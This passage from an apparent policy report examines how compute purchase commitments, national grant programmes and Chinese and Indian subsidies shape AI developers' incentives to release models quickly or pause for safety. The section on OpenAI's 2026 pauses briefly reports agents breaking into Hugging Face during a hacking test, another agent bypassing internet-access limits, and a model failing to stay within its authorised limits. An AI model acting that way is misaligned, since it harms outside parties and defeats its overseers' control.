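Nvidia has taken on similar risks. Its guarantee for a 4.25-gigawatt data centre project in Ohio could cost it up to $105 billion, according to The Energy Mag's *NVIDIA Discloses $105 Billion Liability Cap* (2026). Nvidia removed the tenant's name from the public filing, but GfxSpeak's *Nvidia reports Q2’26–FY’27 earnings* identifies the site as an OpenAI campus.

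Such guarantees let developers obtain more compute than lenders would finance on their own credit alone. The economist Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh told Fortune that the guarantees may protect individual lenders while concentrating risk in the financial system. The guarantees also give chip suppliers a large stake in whether developers earn enough to pay their rent.

The table compares the main deals by how firmly they bind the developer.

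| Deal | What the developer receives | What it owes or must achieve | How binding it is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic and Amazon | Cloud services to April 2036 | At least $110 billion, used or not | Binding unless Amazon seriously breaches the contract |
| Anthropic and SpaceX | Nvidia processors into 2029 | About $3.1 billion a month at full delivery | Either side can leave on 90 days' notice after early 2027 |
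| Anthropic and Broadcom | Leased Google-designed chips | About $161.2 billion in rent before interest | Binding except after a default |
| OpenAI and AMD, first gigawatt | Chips and the first batch of AMD shares | Purchase of one gigawatt, plus conditions on the shares | Purchase is binding |
| OpenAI and AMD, next five gigawatts | More chips and more shares | Further purchases and higher share-price targets | OpenAI can decline |
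| OpenAI and Nvidia, September 2025 | Up to $100 billion of investment | Deployment of ten gigawatts | Letter of intent only |

### How suppliers choose among buyers

Suppliers allocate much of their capacity long before they deliver it. Anthropic buys compute 12 to 18 months ahead, and expects to pay $125–150 billion for Google-designed chips that will arrive between 2028 and 2031. When demand exceeds its supply, it buys extra capacity at short notice, usually at a higher price per unit. Nvidia also has to plan ahead, and has committed $279 billion to secure its own supply and capacity.

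Compute suppliers favour buyers that can make large commitments early. A new developer may offer the same price per GPU hour as an established one, but a supplier planning a factory or data centre will want evidence that the customer can keep paying for years. An established developer can offer its revenue, its shares or a guarantee from another company. It may then use the chips to earn the revenue that secures its next allocation.

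A supplier's bargaining position affects the terms. Nvidia can sell every AI chip it makes, according to Business Standard, while AMD has offered large customers shares to win their orders. Suppliers with their own AI models can also keep chips for themselves. SpaceX trains its Grok models in the same group of data centres where it rents capacity to Anthropic. According to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*, Anthropic lists as a risk that cloud companies may favour their own models when they set prices or grant access to capacity.

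Export licensing can exclude a buyer altogether. Since October 2022 the US Commerce Department has required sellers to obtain a licence before sending the most advanced AI chips to China. Officials consider the chip, the destination, the buyer and the intended use, and can refuse the licence or attach conditions. Since 2023 the rules have also covered Chinese companies' subsidiaries in other countries, so a Chinese company cannot avoid them simply by taking delivery abroad.

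A buyer without a licence can't buy the chips by offering more money. The chips can go to permitted buyers instead, which eases the shortage for them. The excluded buyer can still rent chips remotely, so the licence requirement restricts ownership more tightly than use.

### Why fixed payments could hasten a release

Anthropic's customers mostly pay for what they use, but many of its infrastructure costs are fixed. The company warns investors that slow growth could therefore leave it short of cash and increase the risk of default. Hindustan Times quotes its chief executive, Dario Amodei, as saying on a podcast that if revenue grows fivefold in a year instead of tenfold, "then you go bankrupt".

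New models bring in much of that revenue. Dagens PS's *Anthropics prospekt innehåller både risker och krav på nya modeller* (2026), a Swedish article based on Reuters' reading of the draft prospectus, reports that Anthropic says new models drive customers' use of its services. Many of Anthropic's largest customers have no long-term contract and can cut their spending at any time. A delayed release may therefore cost revenue while the bills stay the same, which would push a developer to release early.

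This argument is incomplete because a bill that is the same under either choice is not by itself a reason to prefer one of them. The same was true of the fixed grant in the earlier example.

A purchase commitment can still affect the choice between releasing a model and waiting in other ways. A developer that rents compute by the hour spends less while it waits, because it serves fewer customers, but one that must pay for unused capacity loses that saving. The pressure to release becomes much stronger if the developer is running out of money, since it may have to release a model to avoid default. Some contracts also have terms that depend on revenue or on a date, such as the higher interest rate on Broadcom's notes and the 2030 expiry of OpenAI's warrant. Large debts may also leave less money to compensate victims of an accident, which weakens liability as a deterrent.

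### The cost of a month's delay

Anthropic's revenue was $16.3 billion in the first six months of 2026 and $33.2 billion in the first nine, so its third-quarter revenue was $16.9 billion, or about $5.6 billion a month. If a new model would add 20% to monthly revenue (an invented figure), delaying it by a month would forgo $1.12 billion.

In the first half of the year, serving customers cost about 15% of revenue, and partner fees and marketing cost another 19%. The calculation assumes that these costs rise in proportion to sales, and that the capacity to serve those sales would be unused without the new model.

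| Billions of dollars | Compute billed by use | Compute already committed |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue forgone | 1.12 | 1.12 |
| Partner fees and marketing avoided | −0.21 | −0.21 |
| Serving costs avoided | −0.17 | 0 |
| Cost of one month's delay | 0.74 | 0.91 |

The commitment raises the cost of delay by $0.17 billion, or about 23%. Most of the pressure to release comes from lost sales, which would matter even if Anthropic had no long-term contracts. If the model added 50% to revenue instead of 20%, a month's delay with committed compute would cost about $2.3 billion.

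The true cost could be lower, since Anthropic has more demand than it can serve and could use the spare chips for existing customers. It could also be higher, because customers who switch to a competitor during the delay may not return.

In either case, Anthropic could easily afford a month's delay in late 2026. Its compute and infrastructure commitments for the year to September 2027 average $5.9 billion a month, but it had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit on September 30. The delay would cost $0.91 billion, about 0.6% of that total.

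The payments look more demanding in later years. According to Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* (2026), about half of the $900.9 billion falls due through 2030. Subtracting the first year's payments leaves roughly $380 billion for the next three and a quarter years, or $117 billion a year. Third-quarter revenue multiplied by four is only $68 billion. Anthropic therefore depends on substantial growth or new funding, and a delay would be far more dangerous after a year of weak sales.

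### What happened when OpenAI paused

OpenAI's behaviour in 2026 is a partial test of the argument. The company interrupted its work several times despite very large spending plans, which included the AMD deal and its share of Stargate, a $500 billion infrastructure project with SoftBank, Oracle and the investment firm MGX.

In July, OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a test of their hacking abilities. OpenAI then paused the reinforcement learning (training by reward) that prepares its latest models for release. The pause lasted two weeks, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company also delayed its largest planned training run until August 28.

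On September 20 another agent got around limits on its internet access. *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (Press Trust of India, 2026) reports that OpenAI responded with a broader pause covering training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. A few days later the company shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. Dagens PS attributes the decision to safety, citing the Wall Street Journal and the Financial Times. *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (Reuters, 2026) describes tests in which the model did not reliably stay within its authorised limits.

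These decisions rule out the strongest version of the argument, that a developer with huge spending plans cannot afford to stop. They are much weaker evidence on whether fixed payments shorten or prevent other delays. OpenAI shared the cost of Stargate with partners and could decline most of the AMD purchases, so its plans were much larger than its known obligations. Outsiders do not know how much OpenAI owed during the weeks it paused. It could also keep selling GPT-6 Astra, so shelving the next version cost it only the extra revenue that version would have earned.

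OpenAI may also have had commercial reasons to wait. After its agents attacked another company, releasing a model that exceeded its authority could have led to lawsuits, new regulation and lost customers. An early release can also be expensive to correct. The New Republic's *Anthropic’s Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects* (2026) quotes Anthropic's warning that it may have to withdraw, retrain or modify models already in use "at significant expense".

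Anthropic's conduct is just as hard to interpret. Amodei called for slower progress on September 12, and the company released Claude Opus 5.5 ten days later. It said the slowdown should apply to future models that could fully automate AI research. On November 9 it released two more models, one day before it set a price range for its shares. Fixed payments could have encouraged these releases, but so could competition from GPT-6 Astra or the coming share sale. Anthropic may also simply have finished its safety tests.

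A better study would compare how long the same developer tested similar models before and after its fixed payments grew. Researchers could also compare developers that can cancel most of their compute with developers that can't, provided both groups had faced safety problems of similar severity.

### How secure supply could reduce the pressure

Long-term contracts may also make it easier for a developer to delay releasing a model. A developer with uncertain supply could lose chips to a faster-growing competitor, so it has reason to keep releasing models that attract customers and investors. As long as Anthropic pays the rent, Broadcom cannot cancel its leases over a delayed model. But SpaceX, which competes with Anthropic, will be able to end its agreement on 90 days' notice.

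Having secured computing capacity can also make additional testing cheaper. If a delayed model leaves some chips unused, Anthropic can assign them to safety researchers without paying more, but those chips are then unavailable for other work, such as serving more customers.

Large cash reserves strengthen this case. Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic still held most of the $141.1 billion it had raised by June 2026, and Observer reports that the company expects another $84.6 billion from the share sale and a private placement. A developer with that much cash can miss several months of additional sales and still pay its suppliers.

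A long contract protects a developer from losing chips but not from losing customers, so its benefit depends on which the developer fears more. The clause that stops the supplier from leaving usually binds the developer too. A contract could guarantee capacity while letting the developer postpone part of its minimum payment during a documented safety pause. The supplier would probably charge for that right, because its own lenders would still expect to be paid.

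## Fixed grants of computing time from national programmes

Researchers and small companies that cannot promise a cloud supplier years of payments can apply to a national programme instead. Three of the largest are the US National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), the UK's AI Research Resource (AIRR) and the European High Performance Computing Joint Undertaking (EuroHPC JU), which owns supercomputers across the European Union. All three award fixed grants of computing time. The rules around these grants can reward speed, especially expiry dates and the conditions for getting a second award, although fixed grants do not do so by themselves.

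### The United States: a short proposal and a matching committee

According to *NAIRR Program*, a call for applications from Argonne National Laboratory's computing centre (ALCF), NAIRR is open to universities, non-profits, government agencies, and start-ups and small businesses with federal grants. Everyone on the project must work through an eligible organisation in the United States. The project must involve AI, and the team must make its research products openly available.

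An applicant can submit a proposal of under three pages at any time. Dahan, Michael and colleagues (2026), in *Getting Access to NAIRR Pilot Resources*, describe the steps that follow. Two or more reviewers, depending on the size and complexity of the request, assess it on six points:

- fit with NAIRR's focus areas
- readiness and potential for near-term progress
- technical feasibility
- need for NAIRR's resources
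- the team's experience
- the estimate of resources required

A committee with a representative from every public and private supplier then matches the selected proposals to machines and may change the amount of computing time. Applicants get a decision within three months of applying, and setting up access takes another one to three weeks. Successful applicants have 12 months to use the time and must report on their progress.

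Applicants calculate their own needs, in units such as GPU hours or dollars of cloud credit. For example, a class of 150 students who each need a GPU for ten hours a week for two weeks would request 3,000 GPU hours. A team that cannot yet estimate its needs can ask for a start-up award, which lasts up to three months and takes at most two weeks to review.

The suppliers' role in matching could matter for safety research, because a researcher looking for flaws in a company's models may not want that company to read the plan. In January 2026 the suppliers included OpenAI and Anthropic. Applicants who request only government-funded resources can ask NAIRR to hide their proposals from its other partners. Companies can also stop contributing. Dahan and colleagues list the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Nvidia as "on pause".

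In September 2026 the National Science Foundation (NSF), which leads NAIRR, announced a permanent operations centre to replace the pilot's temporary arrangements. *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem with the Launch of the NSF NAIRR Operations* (Bruch, 2026) puts the award at $35 million over five years. The San Diego Supercomputer Center will lead the work with the Texas Advanced Computing Center. They will run a single national portal, coordinate suppliers and support users, so the money pays mainly for organising access to compute. NSF says the pilot had by then supported over 800 research projects.

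### The United Kingdom: small awards all year, large ones in rounds

AIRR awards have varied widely in size. Gateway and Rapid Access have no closing date, while the larger routes have opened for limited periods.

| Route | Intended users | GPU hours per project | Closing date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gateway | Researchers, including first-time users | Up to 10,000 over three months | None |
| Rapid Access | Small and medium-sized companies | Up to 20,000 over three months | None |
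| Innovator | Larger research teams and partnerships | 50,000–150,000 over six months | January 2026 |
| AI for Science | Researchers in priority fields, such as fusion and medicine | 200,000 or 1,000,000 | December 2025 |
| AI Open Access | Larger AI projects | 50,000–1.4 million over six or 12 months | July 2026 |

UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the government's main research funder, runs most of these routes. According to UKRI's *Isambard-AI and Zenith AIRR supercomputers*, a member of the programme's staff checks whether each project proposed through Gateway uses AI in a new way, has useful outputs and supports government priorities. Staff then sort the applications into three tiers. Top-tier applications get time first, with priority for people who have not used AIRR before. If there is not enough time for all of them, a partly random draw decides who gets it. Middle-tier applications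 may receive what remains, again partly by lot. UKRI allocates time every two weeks and aims to give access about a month after an application arrives.

Companies must also pay part of the project's cost, because British subsidy law limits public support. For a small company, the compute can make up at most 70% of eligible project costs in a feasibility study and 45% in experimental development, which is closer to a finished product. A small company granted £21,000 of compute would have to cover at least £9,000 of other costs for a feasibility study, or about £25,700 for a development project. Universities do not have to contribute in this way.

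The larger routes get a closer review. Two experts assess each Innovator application, according to the trade site Startup Mag. An independent panel of AI researchers, other scientists and computing experts judged the AI for Science proposals. According to the update history of *AI Research Resource* (2025), the government published guidance for AI Open Access on distributed peer review, in which applicants assess each other's proposals.

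In October 2026, UKRI replaced Cambridge's Dawn supercomputer with a new one, Zenith, on the Gateway route. Isambard-AI in Bristol remains available.

### Europe: regular deadlines and six-month awards

EuroHPC JU controls 35% to 50% of the computing time on its supercomputers, depending on the type of machine. According to EuroHPC JU's *Access to EuroHPC Systems*, researchers from universities, public authorities and companies can apply if they are based in an EU member state or a country associated with certain EU programmes. Access is free. Users must acknowledge the machines in their publications, help publicise the results and submit a final report.

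EuroHPC JU's *Call for Proposals for AI for Science and Collaborative EU Projects* (2025) offers computing time to scientists, the public sector, and companies that take part in EU-funded research projects. Other companies have separate industrial routes. Applicants can apply at any time, but EuroHPC JU evaluates proposals in batches, with six deadlines in 2026. Technical staff and outside experts review each proposal for excellence, for innovation and impact, and for quality of implementation. Successful applicants should have access within a month of the deadline and keep it for six months.

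EuroHPC JU makes these awards in the order applications arrive. This helps teams that can write a proposal quickly, though every proposal still has to pass the review.

### What happens to unused time

Unused computing time cannot be saved for later, so programmes limit how long recipients can hold an award. NAIRR gives them 12 months and tells them to apply only when they can start immediately. UKRI gives Gateway users three months, does not let them postpone the start once they have the award, and grants extensions only in exceptional circumstances.

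Gateway users who have used over 90% of an award and still have time left can also request a single top-up of 50% of the original award. For example, a team that has used 9,100 of its 10,000 hours after two months can ask for another 5,000.

Some computing centres, including NERSC, take time back before an award ends. NERSC is a US Department of Energy centre that runs its own allocations outside NAIRR. Its *Allocation Reductions* describes the 2024 rules, under which projects that fell behind the forecasts in their applications could lose time to other projects. A team that planned to do most of its computing late in the year would have been able to say so in its forecast.

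These rules favour work that uses processors steadily, which can include safety research, because automated safety tests also use a lot of GPU hours. They are most likely to discourage slow human work between runs, such as reading a model's outputs, asking outside experts to examine the model or redesigning an experiment after a worrying result. A programme could protect this work by letting a team pause its award for a documented safety review and offering the hours to other teams in the meantime.

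### Whether supply meets demand

The government hired the consultancy London Economics to evaluate AIRR's creation and first period of operation. Contracts Finder (2025), a UK government register of public contracts, lists the contract as valued at about £265,000 and ending in March 2026. London Economics was to examine how well the government had delivered the programme and whether it had improved access to compute. It was also to look for the intended benefits of more scientific output, a skilled workforce, wider use of AI and safer AI.

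The evaluation, published in November 2026, was favourable and included a survey of users. *The AI Research Resource and the UK's compute needs* (Salmon, 2026) reports that the evaluation called the speed and efficiency of the set-up "remarkable". Universities were the heaviest users, with 414 projects at 43 institutions. Most of the users surveyed said that the benefits outweighed the effort of getting access, and about two-fifths said that access had led to new innovations, products or services.

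Capacity met demand during the period London Economics studied, but there were early signs of a shortage as the government began giving large awards to start-ups. In the University of Bristol's *Stories from a sovereign AI supercomputer*, the director of the centre that runs Isambard-AI said that use in the machine's first year had exceeded expectations. By then, the machine had supported around 1,000 projects and over 4,000 users.

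A finding that capacity is sufficient is ambiguous when the programme sets the size of its own awards. A team that wants 500,000 GPU hours but can apply for only 10,000 appears in the records as a small request, or not at all if it doesn't apply. UKRI budgeted 2 million GPU hours for the Innovator route, enough for 40 projects at the minimum size but only 13 at the maximum.

A separate government-commissioned report by the consultancy Technopolis forecasts far greater demand. According to Salmon, it estimates that UK users now need 33–40 billion GPU hours a year, measured in Nvidia H100 processors, and will need 1.1 trillion by 2031. Demand would grow roughly thirtyfold, compared with the twentyfold expansion planned for AIRR by 2030. Technopolis also estimates that national programmes meet around 15% of current demand.

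These figures are hard to reconcile. Running nonstop, the 5,448 processors in Isambard-AI, the UK's most powerful public machine, would supply about 48 million GPU hours a year. Fifteen per cent of 33 billion is almost 5 billion, about 100 times as much. The two estimates may measure different things, or one may contain an error. Until someone explains the difference, the forecast is weak evidence of how much public compute the UK needs.

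The London Economics findings are also limited because users who received free computing time had reason to praise the programme. A survey of them cannot show what rejected applicants would have achieved with that time, or what the users would have done without AIRR. The contract also ended only eight months after Isambard-AI's formal launch, and many research projects take longer than that to produce results. Safer AI was one of the intended benefits, but none of the results in Salmon's account measures it.

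### The Sovereign AI unit: a grant with a possible investment

In April 2026 the UK launched Sovereign AI, a £500 million fund that supports British start-ups with compute and investment. Computer Weekly's *UK’s Sovereign AI supports supercomputing and drug discovery AI startups* reports that each start-up can receive up to 1 million GPU hours on AIRR's machines. That is 100 times the Gateway maximum, and two such awards would equal the Innovator round's entire allocation.

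The first six recipients of compute were Prima Mente, Cosine, Cursive, Doubleword, Twig Bio and Odyssey. The fund also chose a seventh company, Callosum, for its first investment. Callosum makes software that lets different chips and AI models work together.

Awards of this size can quickly use up a public machine's capacity. If all six start-ups received the maximum and used it within a year, they would take about an eighth of Isambard-AI's total capacity. The fund was also discussing access with around 30 other companies, and if they all did the same, the combined share would be about three-quarters. The actual share will probably be smaller, because not every company will get a full award and Zenith adds capacity, but the calculation shows why London Economics expected a shortage.

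The compute is a fixed grant, but some recipients also gave the government a right of first refusal on later investment. Normally, this means that when a start-up agrees terms with a private investor, it must first offer the same terms to the government. The government can then invest or let the private investor go ahead. It pays the going price, so the right is worth less than an option to buy shares at today's price, but it gives the government a chance to invest in companies that do well.

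This changes the incentive because, although a start-up keeps its GPU hours whether or not it succeeds, the right matters only if the company attracts an investor. The unit's staff may prefer start-ups that look likely to raise money soon. The government describes the arrangement as a path from early support to further funding, which gives recipients a reason to show rapid progress. Investors may also hesitate to spend months studying a company if the government can take the deal, which would make an impressive early result more valuable to the start-up.

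A government investor could use its position to ask for more safety testing, but its interests would be mixed because it would also gain financially from the company's growth. The fund's stated aims are economic growth, national security and less dependence on foreign technology companies. Its first recipients work in areas like engineering biology, biological AI models and national security, where misuse could harm many people outside the company.

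### Where safety enters an application

National programmes have done more to support safety research than to ask all applicants how they will prevent harm. A team can win computing time to study how models fail without showing that its own system is safe to release, while a medical team's excellent precautions may not help its application.

| Call | Safety-related content | Effect on the decision |
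|---|---|---|
| NAIRR, first call, 2024 | Safe, secure and trustworthy AI as the theme | Reviewers assessed fit with the theme |
| NAIRR, January 2026 | Interpretability, security and trust, within one of six focus areas | Reviewers assess fit with the focus areas |
| UK AI for Science, 2025 | Ethical or responsible research and innovation | One of four selection criteria |
| UK AI Open Access, 2026 | Security of research partnerships | Required information, not scored |
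| UK Gateway | Robust and responsible AI among many suggested topics | No separate criterion |
| EuroHPC AI for Science | A focus on ethical AI | Not one of the three named criteria |

NAIRR's emphasis on safety has weakened. Its first call invited projects on safe, secure and trustworthy AI (Dillon, 2024), and the NAIRR Pilot's instructions required reviewers to consider how well projects fit that theme. The broader call that opened in May 2024 listed AI safety, reliability, security and privacy as one of several areas. By January 2026 the list no longer included the word "safety". Interpretability projects still fit well, but so do projects that use AI to speed up scientific work.

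Of the UK calls, AI for Science comes closest to judging how applicants behave. Its panel considered "ethical or responsible research and innovation considerations" alongside scientific promise, ambition and the need for more compute (*AIRR Compute Opportunity*, 2025). These considerations could include misuse, though the notice does not mention it. The notice also gives no weights for the criteria, so a scientifically promising proposal may have been able to win with a weak answer on ethics.

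UKRI asked applicants to AI Open Access about "trusted research", its term for protecting international research partnerships, but assessors did not score the answers. The answers could help staff identify an unsuitable foreign partner, though not choose between two sound applicants when one had a much better plan for testing its model.

An unscored declaration can prevent harm if staff check it and reject applications that break the rules, but it rewards applicants only for meeting the minimum. A scored question gives them a reason to do more, but it also rewards good writing, because reviewers see the plan before anyone has carried it out. To reward completed safety work, a programme would have to review it when the team asks for more time.

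### How renewal can reward visible results

Few AI projects finish within three months, so a team with a small award will often be thinking about the next one. UKRI explicitly linked one award to the next by expecting applicants to its Innovator route to have already used a Gateway award. For teams that had not, it treated the first month as a trial and withheld the remaining computing time until they had shown that their use was feasible and would work at a larger scale. According to Startup Mag, one way to show this was to use at least 10,000 GPU hours in the trial month, equivalent to running about 14 GPUs continuously.

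The prospect of a larger award can matter more to a team than its whole current award. Suppose a team has three weeks left on a Gateway award and can spend them either on improving its benchmark scores or on finding out how its model fails. Better scores would raise its chance of an Innovator award of 150,000 hours from 40% to 50% (both probabilities are invented). The improvement would then be worth 15,000 hours on average, more than the whole Gateway award. This prospect would act like the bonus for winning in the earlier worked example, even though both awards are fixed grants.

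UKRI does not formally require better benchmark scores. Its trial tests whether a team can use the machine well, and a team could pass it by running large-scale safety tests. NAIRR's reviewers look for "near-term progress", which could mean a published finding about a model's weaknesses. How strongly renewal favours performance therefore depends on what reviewers count as progress. Benchmark scores have an advantage because reviewers can verify them more easily than safety.

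Gateway also has two features that reduce the pressure to show visible success. It gives first-time users priority, so a team's earlier results are less likely to help it win another Gateway award. Once an application reaches the top tier, a more impressive proposal does not improve its chances in the draw. However, UKRI presents Gateway as an introduction for new users rather than as a safety measure.

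No published data from the three programmes show whether teams with better scores win more renewals, or whether teams do less safety testing as a result. UKRI could find out by comparing first and second applications and recording how much of each award teams used for testing. The effect of renewal on safety is a reasonable inference from the rules. In a contest with elimination rounds, by contrast, the organiser openly makes continued support depend on results.

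### Evidence from long and short research grants

The best-known evidence on grant renewal comes from biomedical research. *Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2011) compared scientists under two American funders. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute funded people rather than specific projects, for five years at a time. Its first review was lenient, and scientists who lost their funding received two more years at a reduced level. A typical National Institutes of Health grant lasted about three years, paid for a defined project and ended abruptly if the scientist failed to renew it.

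The study compared 73 scientists whom the institute appointed between 1993 and 1995 with about 400 others who had won prestigious early-career prizes. The economists gave more weight to prize winners whose earlier careers resembled those of the appointed scientists, then measured how each group's output changed over time.

The appointed scientists published an estimated 39% more papers than they would have otherwise, and 96% more papers among the most-cited 1%. They also published 35% more papers that attracted fewer citations than their own least-cited earlier work. The increase in both successes and failures suggests that they took greater scientific risks. They were also more likely to move into new topics.

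The length of the funding may not explain all of this. The institute also gave its scientists more money, freedom and prestige, and it chose people it expected to do well. The statistical adjustments account for past achievements but cannot fully capture a selection panel's judgement about who is about to make a discovery. The estimates therefore describe the combined effect of all these factors.

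Applying the results to compute grants is even harder. Even the shorter biomedical grants lasted about three times as long as a NAIRR award and 12 times as long as a Gateway award. The study also measured scientific novelty and influence, not safety. Patient funding might encourage a team to try a safety method that could take years to work, or to publish a test that makes its own model look bad. The same freedom might encourage the team to build a more dangerous system. An AI system that fails in use may hurt people, which a failed biology paper seldom does.

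UKRI already allocates some Gateway time by lottery, so it could measure how a grant's length affects model testing. It could give some winners three months and others 12 months to use 10,000 hours each, then have independent assessors examine how thoroughly each team tested its model. Any difference between the groups would come from the deadline, because they would have the same amount of compute and, on average, similar records.

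## Subsidies that lower the price of compute

A price subsidy grows with the amount of compute a team buys, unlike a fixed grant. City governments in China and the national government in India use such subsidies. The subsidies make both large training runs and safety tests cheaper, so their effect on safety depends on what developers do with the extra compute.

### Refunds for renting GPUs in China

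Beijing E-Town, a high-tech development zone in the Chinese capital, offers 100 million yuan (about $14 million) a year in compute vouchers. Under the zone's guide for applicants, *经开区2026年上半年“算力券”办事指南*, an organisation in the zone rents GPUs, pays the bill and then claims a refund of up to 30%, with a limit of 20 million yuan per calendar year.

The refund covers only the GPU part of the bill, not storage or networking, and the applicant must use the GPUs to train or apply AI models. The supplier must have no ties to the applicant, which makes it harder for two related companies to inflate a bill and share the refund. Applicants submit their contract, invoices, proof of payment and a statement of the compute they used. Outside experts then review each claim, and an audit firm checks the accounts.

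For compute used between January and June 2026, the zone accepted claims from August 31 to September 20. A company therefore has to pay the full rent before it knows whether the experts will approve its claim, which makes the voucher less useful to a start-up that is short of cash. According to the Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing E-Town Launches Real-Time Subsidy Platform for Model Vouchers*, the zone also plans to speed up the compute voucher.

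The annual cap also limits the incentive to rent more, because the voucher lowers the price of further rental only up to about 67 million yuan. A company that rents 40 million yuan of GPUs can get 12 million back, and pays only 0.70 yuan for each further yuan of rental. A company that rents 100 million yuan of GPUs gets 20 million back but pays full price for any more, so the voucher works like a fixed grant. Five companies at the cap would use up the whole annual budget.

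The city government runs a separate voucher with four rates, which Beijing Municipal Bureau of Economy and Information Technology's *算力券政策申报说明* sets out for 2026.

| Recipient | Largest share refunded | Largest refund |
|---|---|---|
| New research institutes working on subjects such as AI agents and AI for science | 50% | 30 million yuan |
| Priority projects with compute contracts of at least 20 million yuan | 20% | 5 million yuan |
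| Open-source projects | 20% | 1 million yuan |
| AI products registered since January 1, 2026 | 10% | 300,000 yuan |

National, city and district support together cannot exceed half the compute cost of a contract. A recipient of the city's voucher that breaks its written undertakings must repay everything within six months of a demand. It undertakes to submit honest paperwork, cooperate with inspectors and obey the law, so an accident would trigger repayment only if the recipient had also broken one of these undertakings. The fourth rate rewards companies for registering new products, but 300,000 yuan (about $43,000) is unlikely to hurry a large developer.

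Other cities are at least as generous. Shanghai announced 600 million yuan in compute vouchers covering up to 30% of rental costs (Shanghai Municipal Government, *Shanghai to expand AI application by subsidizing computing power, LLMs, and more*, 2025). Shenzhen offers 500 million yuan a year and pays up to 50%, or 60% for start-ups, according to South China Morning Post's *Chinese cities offer subsidies to boost access to the computing power*.

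It is unclear how much Beijing has paid in total. China Daily (2026) reported over 700 million yuan since 2023, while CGTN (2026), a state broadcaster, cited the same official but reported more than 7 billion. CGTN added that the money had helped nearly 100 companies cut their compute costs by more than 15%. The lower total is more plausible, because 7 billion yuan would average about 70 million per company, which is hard to reconcile with annual caps of 20 or 30 million.

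### Reduced hourly rates in India

India lowers the price of compute in two steps. First, the government invites cloud companies to bid, and approved suppliers offer their GPUs at the lowest bid. Second, the government pays part of the user's bill. According to a government reply in the Rajya Sabha (2025), the upper house of parliament, the lowest bids averaged ₹115 per GPU hour, and the government would pay up to 40% of an eligible user's compute cost. With the full subsidy, a user would pay ₹69 per GPU hour at that average price.

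In February 2026 the government's Press Information Bureau advertised more than 38,000 GPUs at ₹65 an hour, which is less than $1. Some chips cost more. IndiaAI's *Ready Reckoner for Compute Users*, a price guide from the government's AI mission, listed a set of eight Nvidia A100 chips at about ₹3,176 an hour in March, or almost ₹400 per chip.

Researchers, students, start-ups, small companies and government bodies can apply to IndiaAI with a project proposal and an estimated bill. The portal automatically approves requests for under 5,000 GPU hours, and a committee reviews larger ones each month. Users must start within 30 days or lose the approval. They pay their share directly to the supplier, so unlike companies in Beijing, they don't have to wait for a refund.

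Many of the subsidised GPUs have gone unused despite low prices. *Democratising Compute in India*, a critique published by the think tank Takshashila Institution in February 2026, counted just over 300 users and 15,114 GPUs in use out of about 40,000, and suggested that bureaucratic hurdles might be the cause. By August the government had approved 237 projects for subsidised compute and granted them 9.3 million GPU hours, according to Asianet Newsable's *IndiaAI Mission*. That is equivalent to running 38,000 GPUs nonstop for about ten days.

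The August figure may leave out the largest awards. IndiaAI's undated page *Number of Our Users* lists a total subsidy of about ₹13.3 billion. Dividing that by 9.3 million hours gives over ₹1,400 per hour, about 12 times the average bid, so the two figures are very unlikely to cover the same projects. But reports of weak demand have continued. Business Standard's *Successful GPU bidders likely to offer compute capacity to global firms* (2026) describes low uptake within India in October and a new round in which the government will buy GPU time for five years.

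The size of the subsidy for companies that build large AI models is also unclear. Outlook Business' *Govt Offers 100% Subsidy under IndiaAI Mission to Start-ups* quotes an unnamed source who said that the government pays these companies' entire compute bill and that the 40% rate applies to other work. Yet one of them, Sarvam, reportedly received a subsidy of ₹987 million on a bill of ₹2.47 billion, or about 40%. The government may also take a 1–2% stake in Sarvam in connection with this support, according to Free Press Journal's *Centre May Take 1-2% Stake In AI Startup Sarvam*.

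A developer with a 40% subsidy still has to weigh the cost of each extra hour of compute. If the subsidy covers 100%, extra hours are free to the developer, so the government has to limit their number, and the subsidy becomes a fixed grant.

### When consumers gain more than the subsidy costs

Subsidies can also help people who never rent a GPU, because cheaper compute may lead to better products. Qian, Mehra and Liu (2025), in *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation*, model a developer that sells its AI model to two competing companies. Each company improves it by fine-tuning, which means training it further on specialised data. For example, Harvey and Thomson Reuters fine-tuned OpenAI's models to build legal assistants.

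The developer first sets one price for fine-tuning and another for running the finished product. Each company then chooses how much data to use, V, and then what to charge its customers. Each unit of data raises the product's quality by one unit. Fine-tuning costs the developer c_F × V² in compute, and preparing the data costs the company c_V × V², where c_F and c_V measure how expensive compute and data preparation are. The government pays a share of the developer's fine-tuning cost.

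In this model, a subsidy always raises consumer surplus, the value that consumers get from a product beyond what they pay for it. The developer lowers its fine-tuning price, the companies use more data, and the products improve. But the gain exceeds the government's spending only if:

c_F + 2c_V < ĉ

The threshold ĉ depends on how strongly the two companies compete on price and quality. If compute or data preparation is too expensive, the companies add little data even with the subsidy, and the government spends more than consumers gain. A wasteful subsidy can therefore become worthwhile if compute gets cheaper.

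The rate also matters. In the limiting case where the two companies sell in separate markets and do not compete, the equations give a threshold of 1. The table uses invented values of 0.2 for c_F, 0.3 for c_V and 1 for the AI model's original quality, so the two costs add up to 0.8.

| Share of compute cost the government pays | Consumer surplus | Government spending | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
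| None | 1.78 | 0 | 0 |
| One third | 2.47 | 0.61 | 0.08 |
| One half | 3.06 | 1.25 | 0.03 |
| 60% | 3.57 | 1.85 | −0.06 |

The net gain peaks at one third and turns negative at about 55%. If c_V rises to 0.5, the costs add up to 1.2 and every subsidy loses money. Paying half the compute cost, for instance, adds 0.11 to consumer surplus and costs the government 0.14. (A later passage in the paper recommends subsidies when costs are high, which contradicts the authors' own formal result.)

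The developer always profits from the subsidy. The two companies can lose if compute is expensive, because they prepare more data and the developer charges more for running their products.

These results do not show whether a subsidy makes AI safer. Consumer surplus measures only the benefit to people who buy the products, and the model leaves out the risk of catastrophe and any other external harm. A subsidy could therefore pass this test while increasing the danger to everyone else.

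### A model of performance, safety and disaster

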